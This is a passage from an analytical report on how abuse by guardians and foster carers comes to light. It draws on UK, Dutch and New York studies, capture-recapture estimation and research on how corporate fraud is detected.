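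Software could do most of this matching by finding payments that differ between two lists. This is a simpler task than the one Minnesota's warning flags failed at, and it doesn't require guessing what a typical thief looks like. It is unclear whether many courts would use such a tool. Hurme and Robinson (2022), in a study of how courts monitor guardianships, found that some courts watch guardians closely while others react only to egregious situations.

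Matching a conservator's list of payments against the bank's would not have exposed the Ventura County conservator who hired her husband's care company, because the payments were real and would have appeared on both lists. Someone had to ask who owned the company and whether the clients needed that much care.

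## How abuse in foster care reaches the authorities

Foster children have more ways to get help than most adults under guardianship. Many can say what is happening to them, and in the United States the teachers, doctors and caseworkers they might tell are legally required to report suspected abuse.

Foster children often report abuse themselves. They made 1,880 (62%) of the 3,050 allegations of abuse against foster carers in England in the year to March 2024, according to figures from the inspectorate, Ofsted, reported in Community Care's *10% drop in mainstream foster care household numbers since 2021*. In American adult protective services investigations, the adult concerned made the report in fewer than 5% of cases, although the many self-neglect cases there exaggerate the contrast. Foster children also have a series of adults outside the home whose job includes asking how things are,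 which people under guardianship often lack.

The 62% is a share of all 3,050 allegations, about half of which ended with no further action. In 875 cases the concern remained and went to a fostering panel, which reviews whether a carer is suitable. Other people made 1,170 of the allegations, so the published totals don't rule out that they raised all 875 of these more serious cases.

The figure also doesn't show whom the child told. A girl might tell her caseworker during a scheduled visit, in which case routine review helped her, or she might tell a teacher, who is outside the foster care system. Both count as allegations by a child. If the teacher asked about a bruise and the girl then explained it, the teacher was the first to detect the abuse.

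American statistics are less helpful on this point because the federal government's yearly breakdown of who reports child abuse covers all children, most of whom live with their parents. States also submit individual records that give the type of reporter and the abuser's relationship to the child, so a researcher with access could separate the reports about foster carers. Federal reviewers compare states by the number of substantiated victimisations per 100,000 days children spend in care. That measure includes abuse by anyone, such as a parent during a weekend visit, and a state whose investigators seldom substantiate reports will look safe.

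### The York study

Biehal, Cusworth and colleagues (2014), in *Keeping children safe*, produced the first comprehensive UK figures on allegations against foster carers. Working at the University of York for the NSPCC, a children's charity, they sent a Freedom of Information request to all 211 local authorities responsible for children in care, and 156 replied. The researchers asked how many allegations each authority had received in three successive years and how many it had confirmed. They also asked how often the child had left the home for good, but not who had raised the allegations.

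| | 2009–10 | 2010–11 | 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities supplying figures | 137 | 149 | 156 |
| Estimated allegations across the UK | 2,135 | 2,338 | 2,288 |
| Allegations per 100 foster children | 3.62 | 3.83 | 3.58 |
| Share of allegations confirmed | 21.9% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Estimated confirmed cases across the UK | 468 | 536 | 528 |

The study found fewer than one confirmed allegation per 100 foster children each year. It covered only allegations serious enough to reach the official who oversees investigations of people working with children. It excluded abuse by other children in the home and any abuse outside it.

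Investigators left many allegations undecided, so the study doesn't show that the more than three-quarters they didn't confirm were false. Eighty-five authorities could say what had happened to the allegations they didn't confirm. Of their 1,490 allegations, investigators confirmed 392 (26%) and judged 436 (29%) to be unfounded. They didn't have enough evidence to decide 637 (43%), and 25 cases were still open. The share of allegations that were true could therefore be anywhere from about 26%, if all the undecided ones were false, to 69%, if all of them were true. Investigators confirmed 47% of the allegations they decided.

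Whether an allegation is recorded as "unfounded" or "undecided" may also depend on recording habits. *Maltreatment and Allegations of Maltreatment in Foster Care* (Biehal and Parry, 2010) describes a survey of English agencies in the mid-1990s in which 22% of investigations confirmed abuse, almost the same as in the York study, but the agencies called 50% unfounded and only 20% undecided. Over the fifteen years between the surveys, it is more likely that investigators became less willing to declare an allegation false, or that different kinds of authority answered the two surveys, than that children became so much more truthful.

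The number of recorded allegations also seems to depend heavily on local practice. In 2011–12, English authorities recorded about four times as many allegations per 100 foster children as Scottish ones. Within England, the rate ranged from zero to 27.5 per 100 children. Biehal and colleagues suggest that authorities disagree about what counts as an allegation, though some of the variation may reflect real differences in safety. An authority that records no allegations may have excellent carers or may be handling complaints informally. The American studies Biehal and colleagues cite, all from 2004 or earlier, found confirmed abuse of between 0.27% and 2% of foster children a year, depending on the state.

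The researchers then asked social workers about individual confirmed cases. They sent 159 questionnaires and got back 87, which came from 23 authorities and covered 118 children. Authorities with many confirmed cases were more reluctant to take part, so the sample isn't representative. The social workers' descriptions are still useful because they often explain how the abuse came to light.

### When children tell

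Most of these allegations came around the time of the abuse. Several children told a teacher or a respite carer, who looks after a foster child for short periods to give the regular carer a break. One girl told her respite carers that her regular foster carer had touched her and tried to have sex with her.

Sexual abuse usually took much longer to emerge. In seven of the ten cases of sexual abuse, the authorities found out only long after the child had left the home. Among the other 76 cases that social workers described, Biehal and colleagues count seven (about 9%) in which the abuse came to light late. The sample is small, but the difference is large. Any count of current allegations will therefore miss a good deal of current sexual abuse, because some victims won't speak until they have moved out.

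One girl, called Layla in the study, said that her foster carer's son had abused her from the age of 11 until she left the home at 15. In four of the ten cases the abuser was a carer's son, and in three of those the carers had helped to cover up the abuse. A caseworker who asked only how the child was getting on with her foster parents could easily have missed this abuse.

Children often talked once they felt safe. One girl, whose planned move had nothing to do with suspected abuse, told her new carers within days that her previous carer had shouted in her face and, when she refused her dinner, made her eat it for breakfast. After Chloe left a carer who had smacked her, she disclosed that she had also been shut in her room for long periods. Caseworkers could therefore learn a lot by speaking privately to every child a few weeks after a move, even if the move seemed to go well.

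Children who fear that complaining will make them lose their home are often right. In the York survey, 56% to 63% of confirmed allegations, depending on the year, led to the child's permanent removal. Removal was usually quick, and a child left temporarily and then returned in only one of 83 follow-up cases. Removal may be a relief to a child who wants to go, but very harmful to one who is attached to the family or has a brother there. When authorities did not confirm the allegation, they removed the child in only 13% to 16% of cases. The other children stayed with the carers whom they, or someone on their behalf, had accused.

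### What other adults notice

Very young children depend almost entirely on adults to notice abuse. The York researchers knew the ages of 107 children, 17 of whom were under five. Social workers, teachers, birth parents or other adults connected with the child were more likely to have raised the cases of these youngest children. Teachers have the advantage of seeing the same child most days. In one case, a school reported that a girl was arriving dirty, in clothes that didn't fit, with an untreated skin condition.

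Birth relatives see the child less often but may know them better. In another case, a relative noticed a bruise on a girl's leg during a family visit, the day after the foster carer had been unable to reach the social worker about it. As in guardianship, relatives' motives can be mixed. Biehal and colleagues note that some parents may make unfounded allegations hoping to get their children back.

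Other children can be good witnesses because they may not realise that they are reporting anything. A boy who had spent a week with a foster family mentioned that he hadn't seen Philip, another child there, because Philip had been "bad". A social worker questioned Philip and his brother and learned that their carers locked them in their bedroom or out of the house. Investigators discovered several cases of sexual abuse only while looking into the abuse of somebody else in the same household, such as an adopted daughter.

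These reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. Two brothers, Alex and Daniel, told social workers several times over about five years that they were unhappy, that their foster carer shouted at them and that she had slapped one of them. Their school, one of their friends and an anonymous caller also raised concerns. Four years after the first allegation, professionals concluded that the carer was emotionally abusing the boys but that the harm was not serious enough to remove them, so they gave her training instead. The boys moved only after another social worker and a different foster carer became worried. The boys had had several social workers, which made it harder for any one worker to see the pattern.

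Even a criminal conviction has not always stopped authorities from placing children with a foster carer. In 1976 a carer in Nottinghamshire pleaded guilty to indecently assaulting two nieces, aged 8 and 11, and received probation. The county returned two foster children to him, according to *Children in the care of the Nottinghamshire Councils*, a report by the national inquiry into child sexual abuse (IICSA). The county had no policy for handling such allegations then, and modern procedures are much stricter. Still, this case and that of Alex and Daniel show the same gap between detection and action as the guardianship cases in which people had raised concerns years earlier.

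### Visits, inspections and hearings

Caseworkers sometimes discover abuse on a routine visit. In the York study, a social worker saw a foster child called Ruth arguing with a member of the foster family and asked why. Another foster child, Sheila, said that Ruth was in a relationship with the male foster carer. Social workers removed both girls immediately, and it emerged that he had sexually abused both of them. The discovery depended on the social worker asking about the argument and a second child being willing to explain it.

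Social workers regularly visited a boy called Richard but did not learn that he was being slapped. His carers had told him to keep quiet about it, and he insisted that he wanted to stay with them. He disclosed it only after he had moved. The system would have appeared to be working as intended if judged by the number of completed visits.

In a 1997 government review cited by Biehal and colleagues, William Utting said that social workers should visit regularly and always spend some time alone with the child. Taking the child out of the house is probably better still, because carers may overhear a conversation in a bedroom. But privacy would not necessarily have helped Richard, who had learned to protect his carers.

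English standards expect at least one unannounced visit to each foster home a year. Ordinary visits are usually by appointment, so a carer can tidy the house and stay sober for the afternoon. In eight of the 15 York cases about poor care short of abuse, the concern was a carer's heavy drinking, which had sometimes gone on for a long time before anyone in authority knew. An unannounced evening visit might well have uncovered the drinking, but it would be much less likely to uncover a carer's son entering a girl's bedroom at night.

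The York study doesn't report how many abuse cases began with a visit, so it can't show how often visits detect abuse, or how much it helps to arrive unannounced and see the child in private. It suggests that authorities relax supervision too soon. Just over half of the children had been in the home for more than two years when the allegation arose, and about a quarter for more than five. Biehal and colleagues describe at least two placements with relatives in which minimal supervision over several years allowed poor care to continue. Busy caseworkers spend less time on settled children, and people may mistake a child's silence for contentment.

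Licensing checks are good at finding breaches of written conditions. Between a quarter and a third of the carers in confirmed cases were looking after a child outside the limits of their approval, such as a toddler placed with someone approved for teenagers. An inspector could spot this from the file. But without the same figure for carers who hadn't abused anyone, we can't tell whether such placements are a warning sign or just a result of authorities being short of foster homes.

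Old allegations are probably more informative. In about 45% of the confirmed cases, the same carers had faced an earlier allegation. Some of those allegations may have been false, but a reviewer who reads them together may see what each investigator missed. The reviewer needs the whole record to do this. One authority in the study had stopped using a pair of carers, while other authorities went on placing children with them. Minnesota's courts had the same problem with the conservator whose thefts led to the state's audits.

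Familiarity can also weaken official checks. Biehal and colleagues cite a review of the physical abuse of a baby in Reading. It found that local social workers knew the foster carers well, which had made it harder to judge them objectively. The carers had repeatedly failed to report minor injuries suffered by earlier foster children.

Court hearings are further from the child's daily life. A judge may hear from a lawyer or volunteer who has met the child, but otherwise depends heavily on the caseworker's account. A hearing is therefore better suited to exposing missed visits than to discovering an unreported beating. Biehal and colleagues mention a 2012 English judgment that documented the physical abuse of two siblings in two of the many foster homes they had lived in over 11 years, but came much too late to prevent it.

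### False and undecided allegations

An allegation can seriously harm a carer who has done nothing wrong. Plumridge and Sebba (2016), in *The Impact of Unproven Allegations on Foster Carers*, studied 190 records of allegations from 2013 and 2014 that English fostering services had closed as unproven, a category that includes both unfounded and undecided cases. Services had not offered independent support in 40% of cases. Plumridge and Sebba also interviewed carers from 30 families, most of whom said their treatment during the investigation had upset them as much as the allegation itself. The carers often didn't know what they were accused of or how long the investigation would take.

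Most carers in the 190 records (84%) continued fostering. An earlier pilot of 37 cases had suggested that most gave up at once or within a year. The pilot recruited its cases through an organisation that supports accused carers, so it probably included a higher share of serious cases. The larger study is better evidence of what usually happens, although its interviews left out carers who had lost their approval to foster.

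Roberts, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *'The worst day of my life'*, analysed a 2021 survey that included 471 UK foster carers who had faced an allegation in the previous two years. 25% thought that the authorities had communicated with them sufficiently, and 57% had received no independent support. One carer had no income for five months and went into debt. The survey was voluntary, and carers with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer it. But fostering managers and social workers who answered a separate survey also described high levels of distress and lost income among carers.

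Children bear some of this harm. One carer said in the survey that the family now made sure two people were always present. This may protect the carers from another allegation, but it must be odd for the child, and it leaves fewer chances to confide in one trusted adult. Authorities also remove children unnecessarily. In the York study, a couple initially lied about their young grandchild biting Henry, a foster child. Professionals weren't especially worried about the bite, but they removed Henry and ended the couple's approval because of the cover-up. Biehal (2013), in *Maltreatment in Foster Care*, warns that hasty responses to concerns about poor care can themselves damage children's emotional wellbeing.

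The obvious clues that might help agencies recognise false allegations early are weak. In the Oxford records, only 18% of the children were known to have made an allegation before, so few were habitual accusers. Nearly 60% of the Oxford children had been in the home for less than a year, compared with 24% of the children in the York study's confirmed cases. New placements may produce more misunderstandings, or investigators may find it harder to prove abuse that has only just begun. Either way, an agency that discounted allegations from the first year would dismiss about a quarter of cases like those confirmed in the York study.

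### Missed abuse and false alarms

Even a fairly accurate way of detecting abuse will produce many false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose that carers are abusing 20 of 1,000 foster children. Caseworkers interview all 1,000 in private and suspect abuse in 14 of the 20 real cases, but also in 49 (5%) of the other 980. Only 14 of their 63 suspicions (22%) are correct, even though nobody has lied. Authorities in the York study happened to confirm the same share of allegations.

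The caseworkers could demand stronger signs before acting. Suppose they then suspect abuse in only 2% of the 980 children who are not abused (about 20 children) and in eight of the 20 who are. This would spare 29 innocent households an investigation, but 12 abused children would go unnoticed instead of six. Whether that is better depends on how harmful the investigations are and how bad the abuse is. A smack on the hand and four years of sexual abuse each count as one missed case here, although the second is far worse.

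A shortage of foster homes makes both mistakes more likely to do lasting damage. The number of approved places in mainstream foster homes in England (those not run by the child's relatives or friends) fell from 78,830 in 2020 to 69,825 in March 2025, according to Community Care and Ofsted's *Main findings* (2025). An agency can't easily replace an innocent carer who quits. It may also be slow to believe a child when it has nowhere else to send them. Biehal and colleagues cite an American study in which some workers avoided confronting serious concerns for this reason.

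Agencies can reduce the conflict by requiring much less evidence to investigate an allegation than to remove a child. A private conversation with the child, a call to the school and an unannounced visit do little harm if the carer is innocent. Removing the child immediately can do a lot of harm, so agencies should have a specific reason to think the child is in danger. For the 43% of allegations that investigators couldn't decide, continued visits are usually a better response than removing the child or closing the file. English authorities already do this in some cases, and 575 of the 3,050 allegations in 2023–24 ended with an agreed period of monitoring.

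England may change its rules on how authorities handle allegations and concerns about standards of care. The government consulted on this in February 2026 and published its response, the Department for Education's *Fostering reform government consultation response* (2026), in June. Any reform should consider whether carers are paid during an investigation. Plumridge and Sebba found that independent fostering agencies were much less likely than local authorities to keep paying them. If carers could rely on that income, a social worker would have one less reason to hesitate before following up a child's vague complaint.

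## What surveys reveal that official records miss

The York study could count only abuse that somebody had alleged. To estimate how much abuse goes unreported, researchers mostly use two kinds of survey. In a sentinel survey, they ask professionals such as teachers or care workers about known or suspected abuse of the people they teach or care for, reported or not. In a self-report survey, they ask the possible victims. A Dutch team used both methods to study children in care in 2010, and the two gave very different results.

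### Sexual abuse in Dutch foster and residential care

For *The Prevalence of Child Sexual Abuse in Out-of-Home Care*, Euser, Alink and colleagues recruited 264 professionals from foster care agencies and residential care, which included secure units and juvenile detention. These professionals had worked with 6,281 children in 2010. They described any sexual abuse they suspected had happened that year while the child was in care, including cases nobody had reported. Trained coders then decided which descriptions met the study's definition, which covered acts by other children as well as adults.

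The professionals described 21 victims, seven in foster care and 14 in residential care. To estimate a national total, the researchers assumed that abuse was equally common among children the surveyed professionals didn't work with. The seven victims in foster care were among 3,466 foster children the professionals worked with, and 24,150 children were in Dutch foster care, so the estimate for foster care was 7 ÷ 3,466 × 24,150, or about 49 children. With residential care included, the estimate was 161 children, or 3.5 per 1,000.

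The researchers also visited teenagers in care, who used a laptop to answer 24 questions about sexual abuse. They discarded the answers of 12 teenagers as implausible, such as a report of more than 100 perpetrators, and kept those of the other 329. Almost a quarter of the teenagers (248 per 1,000) reported at least one experience of sexual abuse in care during 2010. The published paper's abstract gives 58 per 1,000, but its introduction gives that figure as the rate for Dutch teenagers in general, and its results section gives 248 for those in care. The abstract of an earlier version, Euser (2012), in *The Prevalence of Child Sexual Abuse in Residential and Foster Care*, also gives 248.

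| Sexual abuse in 2010, per 1,000 | Foster care | Residential care | All in care | General population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, children of all ages | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Professionals, children aged 12 or over | 4.6 | 5.4 | Not given | 0.7 |
| Teenagers, all 24 questions | 168 | 280 | 248 | Not asked |
| Teenagers, four questions | 55 | 194 | 143 | 74 |

The last row uses only the four questions that researchers had also asked Dutch school pupils. The 74 is for a sample of pupils matched to the teenagers in care by education and ethnicity, and the 58 is for the unmatched sample.

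On those four questions, teenagers in foster care did not report significantly more sexual abuse than other teenagers. The foster care figure is based on about six teenagers, and its margin of error runs from 23 to 117 per 1,000, so the risk in foster care could be somewhat lower or somewhat higher than in ordinary family life. The evidence of extra risk in residential care is much stronger.

The figures also include abuse by people other than carers. Among teenagers in foster care who described the abuser, 27% named a foster parent or another adult in the family, 27% a young person in the same home, and 40% an adult from elsewhere (some named more than one person). These percentages come from a handful of teenagers, because only about 20 in foster care reported any abuse and many victims would not say how they knew the abuser. In residential care, 57% named a young person from the same facility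 and 13% an employee.

Official records of abuse in foster care focus much more on carers. *Prevalence and Perpetrators of Child Maltreatment in Foster Care*, a survey of local youth authorities, found substantiated maltreatment of 3.6 per 1,000 foster children a year. About 90% of the perpetrators belonged to the foster family. Investigators who look mainly at foster parents may overlook abuse by an older boy in the same home.

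Physical abuse was also common. *Out of home placement to promote safety* (Euser, Alink and colleagues, 2014) found that 25% of the same 329 teenagers reported physical abuse during 2010, nearly three times the rate in the general population. The rate was higher in residential care than in foster care, and especially high in secure units. Boys reported more physical abuse and less sexual abuse than girls.

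### Why staff and teenagers gave such different answers

The teenagers' figure for sexual abuse is about 70 times the professionals' figure. Part of this gap has nothing to do with missed abuse.

Age explains a little of the gap. The teenagers were all between 12 and 17 in 2010, but 44% of the children the professionals worked with were under 12, and the professionals reported few victims that young. Among children aged 12 or over, the gap shrinks to about 37 times in foster care and 52 times in residential care.

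The definitions also differed. The 24 questions covered experiences such as being shown pornography, which a care worker might never hear about or might not consider abuse. The coders excluded consensual sex between two people under 21, but a 17-year-old with a 19-year-old boyfriend could truthfully tick "An adult has had sex with me". Using only the four questions and only children aged 12 or over, the self-reported rate is about 12 times the professionals' rate in foster care and 36 times in residential care. These lower ratios aren't necessarily closer to the truth, because four questions may be too few to pick up everything that matters. Milder experiences can't explain most of the gap, since teenagers reported abuse involving genital touching at a rate of 123 per 1,000, compared with 1.3 from the professionals.

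Sampling could have made the teenagers' figure too low or too high. Only 51% of those invited took part, and their legal guardians had to agree. Victims may have declined because the subject was painful, or other teenagers may have declined because they had nothing to report. Even if none of those who declined had experienced abuse, the 78 teenagers who reported it would be 117 per 1,000 of the 669 invited. That is still more than 20 times the rate professionals reported for children aged 12 or over.

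*Child maltreatment in numbers* (Euser, 2013), a larger study of the general population, gives a better idea of how much definitions matter. It used reports of all kinds of maltreatment from 1,127 professionals and questionnaires from 1,920 pupils. The coders who classified the professionals' reports kept only the 13 questions that fitted the same definition. Counting only those questions in an earlier school survey cut its estimate from 195 per 1,000 to 95, so the looser definition had roughly doubled the apparent amount of maltreatment. With both definitions and ages aligned, the pupils surveyed in 2010 still reported five times as much maltreatment as professionals and child protection agencies combined (99.4 per 1,000 against 19.8).

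Sexual abuse seems to be much harder to notice than maltreatment in general. On the same four questions, without adjusting for age, the gap for sexual abuse was about 70-fold in the general population and 41-fold in care. The professionals who are supposed to watch over children in care may help a little, but they still knew of very few cases.

A worldwide review that Euser and colleagues cite found a similar pattern. There were 127 victims of sexual abuse per 1,000 children in self-report studies and 4 per 1,000 in studies that relied on informants. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the self-report studies covered all of childhood and most informant studies covered a single year.

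The professionals in the Dutch care study could report their suspicions to researchers without starting an investigation. Some may have protected their employer anyway, but the more likely reason for their low figure is that they didn't know about the abuse. If so, stricter reporting duties would achieve little. Staff need better ways to find out, such as the private conversations after a move that would have helped several children in the York study.

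The teenagers' own figure may also be too low. Of those who reported sexual abuse, 46% would not state their relationship to the abuser, even though nobody at the care facility would see the answer, and others may not have reported abuse at all.

Surveys also help to interpret changes in official records. Between 2005 and 2010, substantiated cases at Dutch child protection agencies rose by 67%, but survey estimates from professionals and pupils hardly changed. Euser concludes that professionals had probably become more aware of abuse and more willing to report it. A rise in recorded abuse by guardians could likewise reflect better detection rather than more abuse, if it followed the opening of a hotline or the hiring of auditors.

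### The "1 in 24" estimate for older adults

*Under the Radar* (Lifespan of Greater Rochester, Weill Cornell Medical Center and New York City Department for the Aging, 2011) is the source of the claim that agencies hear of only 1 in 24 cases of elder abuse. The researchers telephoned a random sample of households in New York State and completed 4,156 interviews about people aged 60 or over. They asked about neglect, theft, and emotional, physical and sexual abuse by people the older person trusted, including paid carers. They also asked protective services, police forces, prosecutors and other agencies how many victims each had served in 2008, and 292 supplied figures.

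| | Survey, per 1,000 in a year | Agencies, per 1,000 in a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any abuse | 76.0 | 3.24 | 23.5 |
| Financial exploitation | 42.1 | 0.96 | 43.9 |
| Neglect | 18.3 | 0.32 | 57.2 |
| Physical and sexual abuse | 22.4 | 1.13 | 19.8 |
| Emotional abuse | 16.4 | 1.37 | 12.0 |

(The agencies' figure in the fourth row leaves out sexual abuse, which they recorded at 0.03 per 1,000.)

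The 1 in 24 figure is an average, and the ratio varies widely by type of abuse. Financial exploitation and neglect, the two types that come up most often in cases against guardians, were also the least likely to reach an agency. A neighbour may overhear an emotionally abusive son shouting but would not notice a theft by bank transfer.

Poor records account for some of the gap. New York had no central database of elder abuse, and some agencies could not retrieve figures for victims they had served. The researchers therefore urged caution about the size of the gap, though they got comprehensive data from the largest programmes. New York also did not generally require people to report elder abuse, so the gap might be smaller in states with mandated reporters.

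Mistaken answers could also have inflated the survey's figure for financial exploitation. A single theft of any size counted, and someone who has mislaid $50 may believe the cleaner took it. If 1% of the people who had not been exploited said they had, this would add about ten cases per 1,000. That is about a quarter of the survey's figure and ten times the number the agencies recorded.

Other studies have produced quite different ratios. The New York report cites a 1998 national study that estimated about five unreported incidents for every reported one, though it also counted self-neglect. A 2009 study by the insurer MetLife estimated that one in five cases of financial exploitation is reported. All of these estimates suggest that most elder abuse goes unreported, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 24.

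Estimates of how often victims report abuse depend heavily on what a survey counts. According to Hoodline's *City Survey Finds Nearly 15% Of Older New Yorkers Faced Abuse* (2026), 14.9% of about 8,600 respondents had experienced abuse or crime since turning 60, and 51.4% of these victims had not told the police. Nearly half may therefore have told them, a far higher share than 1 in 24. But the city's question covered crime in general, and people are probably much more willing to report a mugging than abuse by their own child.

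### People who cannot answer a survey

The New York researchers left out residents of nursing homes and other licensed facilities, as well as people who spoke neither English nor Spanish. Interviewers also gave a short memory test, asking for marital status, date or year of birth, and age. They excluded anyone who could not answer or whose stated age was more than a year off. A later analysis of the same sample, *Prevalence of and Risk Factors for Elder Abuse and Neglect* (2015), describes the participants as "cognitively intact".

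These exclusions were reasonable, since someone who doesn't know their own age can't reliably report last year's bank withdrawals. But they probably removed most older people under guardianship, and the minimum age removed all the younger ones. In Minnesota's audits, about half of the confirmed victims were under 65. The later analysis also found that abuse and neglect were more common among younger respondents, perhaps partly because the sample left out the frailest of the very old.

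The ratio for people with severe dementia could be higher or lower than 24. They are less able to report abuse themselves, but many live in nursing homes, where staff see them every day. A better questionnaire cannot settle this. Researchers could interview a relative instead, but the relative who knows most about the person's care is often the one providing it.

The same problem arises with disabled children. The Dutch researchers excluded teenagers with intellectual disabilities from the self-report survey because the questionnaire would have been too hard for them, so they had only professionals' reports for these children. In *The prevalence of child sexual abuse in out-of-home care* (Euser, Alink and colleagues, 2015), 104 professionals reported on 1,650 children in facilities for those with mild intellectual disabilities. Their reports gave a sexual abuse rate of 9.8 per 1,000, or about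 16 children, nearly three times the rate professionals reported in regular care.

There is no good reason to think the gap is the same as among other teenagers, so we can't simply multiply the 9.8 by the gap found there. Staff in specialised facilities may watch more closely, which would make it smaller. It could also be larger, because Euser suggests that these children may be less able to recognise or describe abuse and that professionals may find its signs harder to identify. The professionals' figure is already high, and it is probably a minimum.

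### Estimating the total from two lists

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate unreported abuse without questioning the victims. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. If few are, the lake must hold many fish they have never caught.

With abuse, the two catches are lists of victims from different sources, such as a court and protective services. If the first list has A names, the second has B, and some names appear on both, the estimated total is:

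N = (A × B) / overlap

Suppose a court knows of 60 people whose guardians have abused them, protective services know of 40, and 12 people are on both lists. Protective services have found 12 of the court's 60 cases, or 20%. If they have also found 20% of all victims, their 40 cases imply a total of 200. The two lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different people, so neither body knows about the other 112.

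This calculation also gives detection rates, which cannot be worked out from a count of known cases. The court has found 60 of the 200 victims (30%), and protective services have found 40 (20%).

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If 16 people were on both lists instead of 12, it would be 150, and if eight were, it would be 300. Spelling mistakes can therefore make the estimate much too high, because a clerk who fails to match "Katherine Olsen" with "Catherine Olson" undercounts the overlap.

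More seriously, the formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that people on one list are no more likely than other victims to be on the other. This is often false, because someone with a persistent sister may end up on both lists, while someone whom nobody visits ends up on neither. Suppose that 100 of the 200 victims are so isolated that neither body could ever hear of them. Among the other 100, the court finds 60 and protective services find 40, with 24 on both lists. The formula gives 60 × 40 / 24 = 100, which is the correct number of victims who could be found but leaves out all the isolated ones.

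The estimate is also too low when one body passes its cases to the other, because those cases appear on both lists though only one body found them. If the two bodies divide the work, the estimate is too high. Virginia's protective services deal with neglect and its commissioners of accounts deal with money, so their lists might share few names even if together they had found almost everyone. With three or more lists, researchers can estimate and correct for some of these connections between lists, but they still can't count people who have no chance of appearing on any list.

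Euser's study of the general population has the numbers for a rough calculation of this kind, although the researchers matched their lists only to remove duplicates. Professionals had reported 760 maltreated children, child protection agencies had about 22,765 substantiated cases, and 104 children were on both lists. The formula gives about 166,000 maltreated children in the Netherlands, compared with the study's own estimate of 118,836. The higher figure is only an illustration, because the professionals' list covered three months and included some occupations much more heavily than others. It would also be too low if many of the professionals had reported the same children to the agencies.

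An American state could try this with guardianship if its court and protective services both recorded when an abuser was a guardian, and were allowed to compare names. But to learn about the most isolated people, it would have to examine a random sample of guardianships. Suppose it picked 300, sent a visitor to see each person alone, and got bank statements directly from the banks. If it found abuse in 15 cases, it could estimate that between about 3% and 8% of its guardianships involved abuse of a kind that such checks can detect. The estimate would include people with severe dementia and people without relatives, because nobody would have to complain for them to be sampled.

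## Employees and journalists: evidence from other frauds and from foster children's benefits

Nobody has counted who first detects abuse by guardians in a representative sample of guardianships. Researchers have made much larger counts of who detects fraud in organisations, which often works like a guardian's theft. Someone with legitimate control of money takes some of it and then writes the records that should reveal the theft.

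### Tips and audits inside organisations

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about people who defrauded the organisations they worked for. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000, and a typical fraud lasted a year before anyone detected it.

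| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| Document examination or account reconciliation | 10% |
| Automated monitoring or surveillance | 5% |
| External audit | 2% |
| Accident, police, confession or other | 12% |

Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21%, vendors 11% and banks 3%, while 14% were anonymous. Since tips started 43% of all cases, employees' tips started about 24%.

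In the ACFE survey, which people usually cite for the value of tips, deliberate checks detected about as many frauds as tips did. The organisations' own checks, from internal audit to surveillance, detected 43%, and external audit brings the total to 45%, slightly more than tips. ACFE points out that tips detected nearly three times as many frauds as the next most common method, but this comparison treats tips as one broad category and splits checks into several narrow ones.

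The 2% for external audit is less encouraging for courts, because a court that reads an accounting once a year is roughly like an external auditor who sees what the company chooses to supply. Frauds that external auditors found had lasted a median of 18 months, compared with 12 for those found through tips and eight for those found through account reconciliation (matching one set of records against another). Minnesota's auditors, who demand receipts and bank statements, do something closer to reconciliation.

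The sample isn't random, because a case could enter it only if somebody brought in a fraud examiner who then chose to describe it to ACFE. The 43% is also approximate, since tips account for only 33% of the 1,044 cases in a separate table of losses by detection method. More basically, these cases differ from guardianship because the victims were organisations, which could pay for an investigation. A guardian's victim usually can't, because the guardian controls the money.

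Seniority also makes a large difference. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of eight months and cost $50,000, while those by owners and executives lasted 23 months and cost $475,000. A guardian is more like an owner, because nobody above them in the household checks the accounts.

### Who exposed large corporate frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied who first detected frauds at large US companies. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. They removed suits that courts had dismissed, most small settlements and other unsuitable cases. This left 216 frauds, which remain alleged because companies settle such suits before a verdict.

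The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to work out who had started the chain of events that exposed the fraud. At least two people coded each case independently, and the researchers coded every case again a year later. Sometimes the famous whistleblower was not the first to detect the fraud. The press called Sherron Watkins the whistleblower at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with detecting the fraud first.

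The company's own management or board revealed the fraud in roughly a third of cases, often after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Of the other 152 frauds, employees were the first to detect 17%, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, and financial analysts about 14%. Journalists and industry regulators each detected 13% first, auditors 10.5%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, 7%. The employees' share may be too low, because employees may have secretly tipped off some journalists.

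When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24%. A reporter gains more from exposing Enron than from finding an irregularity at a little-known company.

Auditors' share of fraud detections rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new standard also gave them more responsibility for looking for fraud. The scandals had frightened auditors, so the standard may not explain the whole increase. But what auditors find evidently depends on what others expect of them. If court review finds little abuse now, that is weak evidence of how much it could find with better instructions and more staff.

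### Estimating the frauds nobody found

Neither of these counts includes frauds that stayed hidden. To estimate those, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, as a natural experiment, an event that happens to treat otherwise similar groups differently. Their method works as follows:

1. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies. After the Enron scandal these companies had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them unusually closely.
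2. The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies.
3. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had foreseen the extra scrutiny, so it could not have deterred anyone from starting these frauds.
4. They assumed that the two groups had committed fraud equally often before the scandal.
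5. They assumed that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, so that the rate discovered there was the true rate.

With these assumptions, the normal detection rate is:

detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

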